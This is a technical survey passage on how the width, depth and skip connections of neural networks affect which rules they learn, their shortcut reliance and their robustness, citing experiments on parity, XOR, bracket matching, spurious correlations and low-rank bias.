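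More data can also do harm. Suppose the 10-bit shortcut is wrong 25% of the time and the 40-bit robust rule 15% of the time, because some labels are noisy. A third rule takes 640 bits but makes no training errors, by exploiting peculiarities of the training data that won't last. The total number of bits needed to encode a rule and its errors is lowest for the shortcut up to 148 examples, for the robust rule from 149 to 983, and for the third rule from 984 on.

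Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch by training an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when it had little data and switched to shape when it had more.

In the other experiment, shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but a pattern of 32 pixels along the edge of the image showed which colour went with which answer, so using colour meant memorising 100 patterns. The network relied on shape when it had an intermediate amount of data, then switched to the patterns and colour when it had more. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch.

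To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) for each rule. They shuffled every feature except one and trained the network on larger and larger samples. At each size, they measured how much worse the network did on the next examples than it did at the end of training, then added up these differences. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. Across all their variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

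The result is impressive, but the predictions came from training the same kind of MLP on each feature separately. It shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will prefer when both are available, but not that either preference follows from a measure of simplicity independent of the network. The networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. For training sets above 500 examples, each point averages only three runs.

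The distinction between short rules and easily learned rules matters for Shah and colleagues' unreliable feature. That feature left 10% of examples undecided, and encoding their labels takes one bit each, or about 4,000 bits for the 40,000 examples they used with seven-band features. They had rotated the data, so both the one-cut rule and the seven-band rule have to specify a direction in 50 dimensions. The seven-band rule needs only five more thresholds, or perhaps 50 more bits. A compressor that counted these bits would switch to the seven-band rule after about 500 examples, but the networks never switched. If L(p) measures ease of learning instead, the seven-band rule could easily require thousands of bits, and staying with the shortcut would be consistent with the theory. Marty and colleagues didn't test the theory on these data.

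They also didn't vary the network's size. A network too small to memorise 100 patterns would have to keep using shape however much data it had, which is the benefit advocates of minimal networks hope for. But if it were also too small to recognise digits, it could only use colour in the first experiment.

### When two rules fit equally well

When two rules fit the training data perfectly, the compression formula depends only on L(p), so the simpler rule should always be chosen. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on a counting rule and a nesting rule, which directly tests this prediction.

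Each transformer had to accept or reject a string of brackets. The strings it had to accept were properly nested, and those it had to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It could therefore fit the data either by checking that the numbers were equal or by checking that the brackets were nested. Strings such as ")(" distinguish the two rules, because the numbers are equal but the brackets aren't nested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, report how the transformers handled 1,000 such strings:

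| Behaviour on the new strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the counting rule | 61 | 0 | 5 | 66 (24%) |
| Follows the nesting rule at least 90% of the time | 0 | 15 | 13 | 28 (10%) |
| Goes by the first bracket | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 (7%) |
| Anything else | 11 | 75 | 72 | 158 (59%) |

All 270 networks had at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but only three followed the nesting rule without exception.

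If networks favour the rule with the shortest description, they should learn counting, because nesting requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and also that no closing bracket comes before its partner. One-layer transformers fit this prediction, but two-layer ones leaned towards nesting. Weight decay, a training technique that shrinks the weights and is often thought to favour simpler rules, pushed transformers with one or three layers towards counting but those with two layers towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings. That may be right, but then "networks prefer simple rules" predicts nothing unless researchers measure simplicity separately for each architecture, as Marty and colleagues did for their MLP.

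Transformers that differed only in their random seed could also differ by more than 90 percentage points in how often they followed the nesting rule. The number of attention heads (parallel components within each layer) made no significant difference. Li and colleagues describe this comparison as a test of width, but the transformers with four heads had the same number of weights as those with two, so it provides little evidence about overparameterisation.

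The 18 transformers that classified new strings by the first bracket used a rule that doesn't fit the training data. It accepts every nested string but also half the strings it should reject. These transformers must have used something else to correct the rule in training, and the correction failed on the new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer transformers trained without weight decay. So a network that fits its training data can still classify new inputs by a shortcut that doesn't fit that data.

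The training data can also affect which of two rules a model learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes a task in which transformers turn English statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the mix of sentence types in training determines how likely each rule is. When the mix favoured neither rule consistently, the runs that stabilised scored near either 0% or 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, depending on the seed.

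Researchers have found much stronger preferences in one-hidden-layer MLPs trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a multiplication that obeys certain laws. For example, S₄ consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, and multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A₄ × Z₂ also has 24 elements, made by combining 12 of those rearrangements with an on-off switch. The MLPs trained only on products that are the same in both groups. Of 10,000 runs, 6.5% learned the full table of S₄, 0.5% learned that of A₄ × Z₂, and 93% learned neither. With two larger groups of 120 elements, about 4% of 100 runs learned the table of S₅ and about 6% learned that of A₅ × Z₂, which is too few to show a preference.

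The MLPs that learned S₄ tended to have a lower learning coefficient than those that learned A₄ × Z₂, so they were simpler by that measure. But many that learned neither table also had a low coefficient, and the measure requires a trained network, so it couldn't have predicted which table an MLP would learn. A second measure depends only on the groups. Every finite group has basic components, each with a dimension, and the measure raises each dimension to a fixed power above 2 and adds the results. The dimensions are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for S₄, and six 1s and two 3s for A₄ × Z₂. With a power of 3, the totals are 64 and 60, so A₄ × Z₂ is slightly simpler by this measure, yet the MLPs learned S₄ 13 times as often.

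## What does extra width do?

Some rules are hard to learn even when no simpler rule fits the data. In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits and the label is the parity of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter, and if it ignores even one of them, it can predict the label no better than chance. With n = 100 and k = 3, an MLP with three hidden units can compute the rule, but there are 161,700 possible sets of three bits.

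In *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained MLPs with one hidden layer of ReLU units on this task. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the training set from 100 to a million examples, and counted the successes in 50 runs for each combination. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Wider networks needed fewer examples and fewer training steps to succeed, and the researchers found no harm from extra width in this task.

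In some runs near the boundary, the network fitted its training strings long before it did well on new ones. Those networks could already fit the data, so width must have helped with the second factor, P(robust given that it fits). The test strings came from the training distribution, but a network that is correct on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings is also correct under any shift that only changes how common each string is. A test sample covers a tiny fraction of those strings, so the success rates are good but imperfect evidence of robustness.

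### More chances of a lucky start

Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit of width as a parallel search. In one of their theorems, each hidden unit starts with s of its n incoming weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0. A lucky unit, whose s inputs include all k relevant bits, needs on the order of s^(k−1) examples to pick them out, while a unit connected to every input needs on the order of n^(k−1).

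Take n = 100, k = 4 and s = 11. A lucky unit needs about 750 times fewer examples than a fully connected one, but only one unit in 11,900 is lucky:

| Hidden units | Chance that at least one is lucky |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 99.98% |

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary starting weights, but the experiments showed a similar trade-off with those too.

By this count, a thousand restarts of a ten-unit network draw as many units as one network with 10,000. Edelman and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the resources that gradient training needs, in which more attempts can make up for a narrower network. But if the networks can memorise a small training set, the practitioner needs held-out strings to identify the run that generalises.

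The same group tested wide MLPs on 16 real tabular data sets, where the answer often depends on a few columns. Extra width improved ordinary test accuracy on almost all of them, but the group did not test the networks under distribution shift.

### When a minimal network misses a pattern

Random initialization matters even for XOR. In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) coded the inputs as −1 and +1 and used h hidden ReLU units with output weight +1 and h with output weight −1. The network had no biases, and training changed only the incoming weights. The smallest such network that can compute XOR has four hidden units (h = 2). One solution is |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is the earlier four-unit formula for the whole plane with its sign reversed.

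The two positive units need to point towards (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each starts out on one of these two sides with equal probability, and training never turns it round. Both start on the same side half the time, which leaves a pattern that neither can detect. The same is true of the negative units, so all four patterns have a unit in only a quarter of runs, and the minimal network fails at least 75% of the time. The chance of a missing pattern is 1 − (1 − 2^(1−h))², which shrinks quickly with width:

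| Hidden units | Chance that some pattern has no unit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 12 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.4% |

For more than 32 units, Brutzkus and Globerson proved that training succeeds with a probability above 99.7%.

In the next task, unlike in this XOR task, a network with a missing pattern can still fit the training data, which is more worrying for the case for minimal networks. The input is a row of pairs, and the answer is "yes" if the two numbers agree in at least one pair. Each unit in the convolutional network computes a response to every pair and keeps the strongest. Four units are again enough.

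Suppose every "yes" example in training contains all four possible pairs, and every "no" example contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A network can fit this data by detecting (1, 1) and ignoring (−1, −1), and the minimal network does so if both of its positive units end up detecting (1, 1). If new inputs include "yes" cases with (−1, −1) but not (1, 1), that network gets all of those cases wrong.

Brutzkus and Globerson proved that, under these conditions, the minimal network fits the data with a wrong rule in at least 33/48 (69%) of runs, so it reaches a robust solution in at most 31%. As with |x|, a network with exactly the right number of units can still learn a shortcut. A network with 240 or more units learns the correct rule in over 99% of runs.

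Another experiment used 12 training examples, some of which did not contain every pattern, and 100 runs per network size. Training error reached zero in 62 of the runs with four units and in all 100 runs at each of the largest sizes. Among the runs with zero training error, the average test error still fell as width increased.

The guaranteed advantage of width depends on the data. If 98% of the examples in each class contain all the patterns possible for that class, a wide network needs two examples to get below 0.5% error with 95% confidence, while the minimal network needs at least 129. If 70% or fewer of the examples contain all the patterns, the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage for width.

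Extra units are unusually unlikely to create new wrong rules in this task, because the output depends only on which of the four pairs occur in the input, which leaves just 15 distinct cases. The extra units also clustered around the same few directions during training. Brutzkus and Globerson saw similar clustering in a network with 120 filters trained on handwritten digits. When they started a four-filter network from the centres of four clusters, it nearly matched the large one, so the small network usually did worse because training failed to find good filters, not because it had too few.

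### Why very wide networks can stop learning features

Extra units help in these examples because training moves them towards useful features. In a very wide network with standard starting weights, they may hardly move at all. Write a network with m hidden units as

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)],

where φ is the activation function and the numbers aᵢ and the sums wᵢ·x start out around 1 in size. The terms have random signs at first, so they partly cancel and their sum is about √m. Dividing by √m keeps the output around 1.

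Training pushes all the units in whatever direction reduces the error, so their changes add up instead of cancelling. If each unit's output changes by ε, the network's output changes by up to m × ε/√m = ε√m. So to change the network's output by 1, each unit needs to change by only 1/√m, which is 10% with 100 units and 1% with 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, training is lazy, meaning that it leaves the hidden features as random as they were at the start and only finds a way to combine them. If the sum is divided by m instead of √m, each unit has to change by about 1 at any width, and training is rich.

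Width loses its advantage on sparse parity when training is lazy. Edelman and colleagues note that a lazy network needs on the order of n^k examples to learn the rule, however wide it is. Brutzkus and Globerson's networks were far from lazy, because their starting weights were tiny (a standard deviation of 0.00001 in the pair-detection experiment) and had to grow many times over.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied how laziness affects learning a rule that should transfer to new items. An MLP takes two symbols, each a list of d random numbers, and classifies them as the same or different. It trains on pairs made from L symbols and is tested on symbols outside that set, so a network that memorises which training symbols go together would fail.

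They show by hand that four ReLU units are enough for high accuracy. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers in each symbol, the network computes

f = |S₁ + S₂| − ρ|S₁ − S₂|.

This is Brutzkus and Globerson's XOR solution with a weight ρ on the second half. When the symbols are identical, the second half is zero and the output is positive. When they differ, the output is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, so the error rate for different symbols is 6% with ρ = 10 and 0.6% with ρ = 100.

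Trained networks in the rich regime learned weights with this structure. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for their accuracy on new symbols, which gives 91% after three training symbols, 97% after five and 99.99% after ten, whatever d is. Their simulations closely matched the formula. Lazy networks could also learn the task, by using statistical differences between the two kinds of pair, but they needed many more training symbols. The proven upper bound on their error shrinks roughly as e^(−L/d²), so doubling the length of each symbol may require up to four times as many training symbols.

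The same pattern appeared when the MLP compared two blocks of black and white squares, or two shapes that might be rotated. Richer networks needed fewer training shapes and handled larger images better. On photographs, where "same" meant in the same category, the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted. Each setting had six runs, enough to show large differences in average accuracy but not to estimate success rates.

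### Separating laziness from width

Tong and Pehlevan controlled richness with a number γ that divides the network's output. When γ is small, the output is so sensitive to the weights that tiny changes are enough to fit the data, and training is lazy. In some common set-ups, γ is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a network 100 times as wide has a tenth of the γ. Tong and Pehlevan set the starting weights and learning rate so that γ didn't depend on width. A network of any width could then be rich or lazy, and their comparison measures the effect of laziness alone.

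Widening a network without adjusting its starting scale also changes how lazily it trains. Springer and Kenyon did this, so their wider Game of Life networks may also have been lazier, and their results could understate what width can do with better scaling.

### When large models memorise the exceptions

Rich training doesn't protect a network from a shortcut that works on most of the training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how model size affects performance on the examples where such a shortcut fails. The two tasks were to tell blond from non-blond hair in photos of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender, and to tell waterbirds from landbirds, where most waterbirds have water in the background.

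They divided each data set into four groups (such as blond men and blond women in the hair task) and recorded the highest error rate among them. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that small groups counted as much as large ones in training. For the hair task, they varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. For the birds, they passed the output of a fixed, pretrained network through 1 to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained only the final layer. They also used random ReLU units on an artificial data set they made.

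| Task | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models had zero training error, while the small ones did not fit all their training data (the smallest hair network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group). The large models also had better average test accuracy.

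Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a model large enough to memorise examples tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. In their artificial data, the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 10% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that follows it has to memorise 300. The correct feature consists of 100 noisy numbers, each equal to the label (−1 or +1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Their average has a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign 16% of the time. A model that relies on it would have to memorise about 476 examples, which is more than the shortcut requires. If the shortcut were wrong on half the examples, following it would mean memorising 1,500, and the correct feature would require less memorising. In the experiments, large models did outperform all the small ones when the groups were of equal size.

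A small model can't memorise 300 exceptions. With the extra weight on the minority groups, following the shortcut would leave it with a large training error, so it has to use the correct feature. But the extra weight stops working once a model can get every training example right. In the kind of training they analysed, such a model ends up with the class boundary that has the widest margin around the examples, regardless of how much weight each example had. They proved that in a simplified linear model with a very small minority, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when the model has enough room to memorise, and can be below 1/4 when it has none.

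Large models did much better when Sagawa and colleagues removed examples from the bigger groups until all four groups were the same size. This left 3.4% of the hair data. A large network trained on that fraction had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data, and the two networks had about the same average error. With balanced data, a larger model did better both on the worst group and on average. So extra width can help or hurt the same kind of network, depending on how often the shortcut fails in the training data.

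### What later work found

Small models had an advantage in these experiments only when training used knowledge of which group each example belonged to. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the extra weight on minority groups, worst-group error was high at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this ordinary kind of training more closely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Across several convolutional networks and a transformer, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on waterbirds and on a language task. Pretraining may matter here because a model that starts with good features has less need to rely on a shortcut.

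How experimenters balance the data also changes the result. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that giving equal weight to each class, without any group labels, can greatly alter how worst-group accuracy depends on model size. Reweighting doesn't always fail in large models, either. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) finds that in one family of large linear models, weighting the minority more heavily improves robustness but reduces average accuracy.

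*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives a clearer argument for minimal models. The correct rule in the paper is a weighted sum of some of the inputs plus noise, so the minimal network is a linear regression with no hidden layer. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, this network learns on average no dependence on the spurious inputs, even if they are strongly correlated with the correct ones.

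A penalty on the weights changes this. Suppose the label is x, and a spurious input y has a correlation r with x, both with variance 1. The model predicts ax + by and minimises the average squared error plus λ(a² + b²). The best weight on the spurious input is

b = λr / [(1 + λ)² − r²].

Without a weight penalty (λ = 0), the weight b on the second input is zero. With λ = 0.05 and a correlation of r = 0.9 between the two inputs, b rises to 0.15 and the weight a on the first input falls to 0.82. Spreading the prediction over both inputs lowers the sum of the squared weights, which reduces the penalty.

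Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide layer of random, untrained hidden units behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even when the designer sets none. If each input consists of d correct and d spurious numbers and there are n examples, the built-in penalty is 2d/n times a factor that measures how far the activation function is from a straight line. Widening the layer further once the theorem applies doesn't remove the penalty. The hidden units never change in this model, so it describes an extreme case of lazy training. Bombari and Mondelli also trained the hidden layer of an overparameterised ReLU MLP on coloured digits and on photos of boats and trucks, and it too relied on the spurious feature with little or no penalty. That experiment doesn't show how a narrower MLP would have compared.

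Neither result settles the question for distribution shift in general. Sagawa and colleagues cite other research in which larger models performed better under some shifts, and conclude that the effect of size depends on the data, the kind of shift and the training method.

### Two theorems about small perturbations

Researchers sometimes cite theorems that connect width with robustness as if they answered this question. The best known is by Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a network with p weights fits n examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some random noise. If it fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then under certain conditions on the data and the weights, its output must change at a rate of at least about

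√(nd/p)

somewhere in the input space. A network with 100 times fewer weights therefore has a minimum sensitivity ten times as high. To memorise noisy data smoothly, a network needs about nd weights, far more than the n or so it needs just to memorise them. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that stable classifiers need overparameterisation.

The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that training a wide network will produce one. The law also doesn't apply to a minimal network that fits a noise-free rule. For example, the XOR solution |x₁ − x₂| has a maximum slope of √2 regardless of the number of training examples.

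*Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a network's output changes on average when its input changes slightly. It proves that width improves this stability in overparameterised networks and harms it in underparameterised ones. The effect of depth depends on the starting weights and on whether training is lazy. These results are more complicated than the paper's own summary, which is that width is good and depth is bad.

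Both theories concern sensitivity to small perturbations, which the XOR network that was wrong at (3, 1) also withstood.

### More successes or better ones

Average accuracy can rise because more runs succeed or because successful runs score higher, and extra width can raise one while lowering the other. Zhao and colleagues measured the two effects separately in small transformers, which they widened by adding attention heads. For addition, width raised both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy. Many runs switched from failure to success over a narrow range of sizes, but the probability of success rose gradually. Training only one model at each size can therefore make a gradual change in the odds look like a sudden breakthrough.

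The results were different for counting. The transformers learned to count sequences of up to 30 numbers, and a run was successful if the model got at least half of the sequences of length 60 right. As width increased, the share of successful runs fell over a middle range of sizes and then recovered, while the accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout. Average accuracy across all runs can therefore be misleading. Suppose that widening a network reduces the share of successful runs from 60% to 40% but raises their accuracy from 70% to 85%. If failed runs score zero, the average drops from 42% to 34%, although anyone who can discard failed runs would prefer the wider network.

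Researchers who look for the minimal size by training networks may overestimate it. In the addition task, all 200 runs with a single attention head failed on longer sums, while some runs with two heads were highly successful. Zhao and colleagues take two heads as the minimum capacity for the task. But the true success rate with one head could still be as high as 1.9%. The single-head transformer might be able to represent the rule but rarely learn it, like the minimal Game of Life network.

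They looked for the same clusters in language models by resetting the last layers of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models and training each 20 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights never learned the answer format, while others scored at or above chance. All 20 runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored above chance. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference.

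## What do extra depth and skip connections do?

Extra depth lets later layers reuse what earlier layers have computed, whereas extra width adds units within a layer. This reuse can make the minimal network much smaller, as it does for parity.

The parity tree described earlier uses three units for each XOR block. With ReLU units, two are enough, because the next layer can add their outputs through its incoming weights. Eight bits need four blocks in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third, which makes 14 hidden units, or 2(N − 1) for N bits. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same parity with eight, so the tree does not reduce the number of units.

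A far smaller deep network computes the parity of eight bits with three layers of two ReLU units. Each layer uses its two units to compute a distance. Let s be the number of ones among the bits. The first layer computes |s − 4|, which is at most 4 and is odd exactly when s is odd. The second layer takes that number's distance from 2, and the third takes the result's distance from 1, which gives 1 if s is even and 0 if s is odd.

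| Network (fully connected, with biases) | Hidden units, 8 bits | Weights, 8 bits | Hidden units, 128 bits | Weights, 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 8 | 81 | 128 | 16,641 |
| Tree of XOR blocks | 14 | 121 | 254 | 27,561 |
| Repeated distances | 6 | 33 | 14 | 297 |

In the 128-bit tree, only 762 of the weights need to differ from zero.

Skip connections reduce the number of units further. Wilamowski, Hunter and Malinowski, in *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks*, give N hidden units for one hidden layer and N/2 if the inputs also connect directly to the output. If each unit also receives the outputs of all earlier units, between log₂(N + 1) − 1 and log₂(N + 1) are enough, which is six or seven for 127 bits. (The figure of N for one layer is easier to state than to prove. Fung and Li (2001), in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold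 Gates*, proved that it is the minimum for up to four bits, using units that output only 0 or 1.)

Some papers claim a much larger advantage for depth because a shallow network would need on the order of 2^N units to compute parity, but that figure applies to networks of logic gates. *Learning Functions* (2016) cites a classical proof that small circuits of fixed depth cannot even approximate parity well. An AND gate detects one combination of inputs, whereas a ReLU unit can add up the ones. Mingard's toy network needed so many units for parity for the same reason.

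### Finding the compact network

A compact deep network is only useful if training can find it. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) built the XOR tree by hand from sigmoid units, for inputs of 16 to 128 bits. They then moved the network away from this solution by adding random noise to its weights, and trained it again. Training brought the error back to zero when they added a little noise, but the error stayed large when they added more. Each 32-bit run used 100 million random strings, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure.

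They then fixed the tree's wiring and let training change only the weights that the solution uses. The network recovered from more noise than before, but still failed from ordinary random starts. Spare connections therefore can't fully explain the failure, since this version had none.

Depth may not be the main problem either, because parity of many bits is hard for any network that learns from examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that networks with standard random starts do learn the parity of k relevant bits out of n, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Even MLPs with k hidden units, the minimum, learned it, though less reliably when each training step used few examples. With n = 32, n^k is about 33,000 for k = 3 but about 10⁴⁸ for k = 32, and Nye and Saxe's task required the parity of all 32 bits. They didn't train a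 shallow network on the same task, so their result shows that training doesn't reach the compact solution, but not whether it would reach a shallow one. In a small unreviewed experiment by cybertronai, networks with one hidden layer of N units learned N-bit parity from all five seeds at three bits, from one seed at six bits and from none at seven.

Nye and Saxe's other task was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of n numbers as a sum of waves. It is a linear function, so one layer with n² connections can compute it. The fast Fourier transform computes the same function with log₂ n layers in which each unit has two incoming connections. For n = 32, it uses 320 connections instead of 1,024. Nye and Saxe trained deep networks without activation functions and computed the error exactly over all inputs, which is equivalent to unlimited data. They penalized large weights to encourage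 sparse solutions. Only networks whose initial weights were close to those of the fast Fourier transform learned its sparse wiring.

Failing to find the compact solution matters less here, because a dense linear network that computes the transform exactly is correct on every input. It is therefore as robust as the fast version, though larger.

### Deeper networks prefer fewer directions

Depth also affects which solution a network reaches when many solutions fit the training data. The simplest case is a network without activation functions, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The product of the layers' matrices can't have a higher rank than any one of them, so a single narrow or low-rank layer limits the rank of the whole network.

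Even when no factor has low rank, a long product comes close to it. Take the two-by-two matrix that keeps the first number and halves the second:

| Layers | First number multiplied by | Second number multiplied by | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0039 | 0.03 |

The last column is the measure from *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021). It equals −Σ p ln p, where each p is one stretching factor divided by the sum of all the factors. Two equal factors give ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and a matrix of rank one gives 0.

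Training amplifies the effect because, with extra layers, each step changes the directions the network already weights heavily much more than the others. If a single weight w multiplies a direction, a training step changes w by some amount c. If two layers multiply the same direction by a and b, the step changes the product ab by about c(a² + b²), which is 2c when a = b = 1 but only 0.02c when a = b = 0.1.

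Huh and colleagues drew thousands of random networks with 1 to 16 layers, with and without ReLU, and found that the effective rank of their features fell with depth. The pattern held after training with several algorithms. Shallow networks still tended to end at a higher rank than a 32-layer network when given the same low-rank start. Alexander and colleagues' theorem about random fits to low-rank matrices relies on the same tendency of deeper networks toward lower rank.

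The bias can also stop a network from fitting its training data. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks on linear functions. Shallow networks reached zero training error at every rank from 1 to 64, but deep ones had more difficulty doing so as the rank increased, and none of the many settings the researchers tried fixed this. For a high-rank rule, extra depth therefore lowers the first factor, P(fits the training data), even though a deeper network should be able to compute everything a shallow one can.

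Under distribution shift, low rank can help or hurt. Suppose a network receives two numbers that are always equal in training, and has to output two numbers. Copying the inputs and giving their average twice both fit perfectly:

| Rule | Matrix | Rank | Output for (3, 3) | Output for (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | (3, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Average | rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 1 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

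A preference for low rank favours averaging the two inputs. This is the better rule if they are noisy readings of one quantity, but if they are separate quantities that happened to agree in training, the network fails when they differ.

Huh and colleagues tested only ordinary accuracy. In one experiment, networks of every depth fitted the training data, but those with four or eight layers did better on new examples than shallower or deeper ones. They also replaced each layer of a convolutional network with a product of several matrices. This adds weights but does not let the network compute any new functions, so it separates the bias of depth from the extra capacity that depth usually brings. On photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.2% with two matrices per layer and 63.5% with four, then fell to 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the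 gain shrank from 1.8 points in an 8-layer network to 0.4 in an 18-layer one, and networks with 34 or more layers became less accurate.

### Depth and the easier feature

A network that keeps only the strongest directions in its input may keep the wrong ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. The paper's artificial data embedded two features in 100 input numbers. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other feature, a shortcut, was less predictive but up to 64 times as large.

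Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information, so it doesn't change an ideal classifier's predictions. In the setting used to study depth, the shortcut was right 85% of the time, and the two features were correlated within each class. The best possible classifier in that setting gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Using the shortcut adds only 0.7 percentage points to its accuracy.

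Hermann and colleagues tested a trained network on 900 combinations of the two features, spaced on an even grid. In many of these combinations the features disagree, which is rare in training. They measured how closely the network's answers followed each feature and subtracted the same measure for the best classifier. The result, called the shortcut bias, is 0 when the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does.

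The bias of ReLU MLPs increased with depth. Networks without activation functions showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. When the features differed enough in size, networks preferred the shortcut even though it was the worse predictor. These results are averages over ten runs per setting. The experiment varied width and depth on a grid, so deeper networks of a given width also had more weights, and part of the effect could come from the number of weights rather than depth itself.

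The paper also derives the bias for a very wide network with one hidden layer under lazy training, using several approximations. Let a be a feature's size in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which is larger for better predictors. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, but a ReLU network is biased towards the larger one if it also has the larger aμ. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the shortcut only has to be 1.24 times as large as the core feature for the network to favour it. A shortcut that is right 55% of the time has to be about ten times as large. The theory gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

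This is one of the clearer cases for minimal networks. The best boundary between the classes is a straight line, so the minimal network has no hidden layer, and that network is also the least biased. The advantage may not hold for all data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses linear networks with the same kind of theory and finds that they too can learn shortcut features faster and weight them more heavily after training converges.

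Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections. It relied more on the larger of two objects in an image even when the smaller one was more predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking or removing parts of the background made it rely more on the bird. Skip connections evidently don't prevent a bias towards available features, but the paper doesn't compare the network with a version without skip connections.

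### How a skip connection works

In a plain network, each layer replaces its input with something new. In a residual network, a block of layers adds a correction to its input instead. If h is the list of numbers entering the block, the list that leaves it is

h + Uσ(Vh),

where V and U are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. The first term is the identity path, along which h passes unchanged.

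To train an early layer, gradient descent has to know how a change there affects the output. With one number per layer, that effect is a product of slopes. If each layer of a plain network has a slope of 0.1, then after 20 layers the effect has shrunk to 10⁻²⁰, and the early layers get almost no gradient. If each block of a residual network contributes the same slope of 0.1 on top of the identity path, its total slope is 1.1, and the effect after 20 blocks is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. (Well-chosen starting weights can also keep the slopes of a plain network near 1, but nothing holds them there during training.)

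Multiplying out the product shows why people describe a residual network as a collection of shorter ones. For three blocks with slope a,

(1 + a)³ = 1 + 3a + 3a² + a³.

The 1 comes from the path that skips every block, the 3a from the three paths that pass through one block, and so on. Twenty blocks have about a million paths, but with a = 0.1, the paths through at most four blocks account for 97% of the total slope. Most of the gradient therefore comes from short paths, as it would in a shallow network. The same expansion works for layers with many units, with matrices in place of a.

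### Switching off a spare layer

If U is zero, the block's output equals its input, whatever V is. A spare layer in a plain network has to learn to copy its input, which requires a weight of one in the right place for every unit and zeros everywhere else. A ReLU layer can only copy positive numbers this way.

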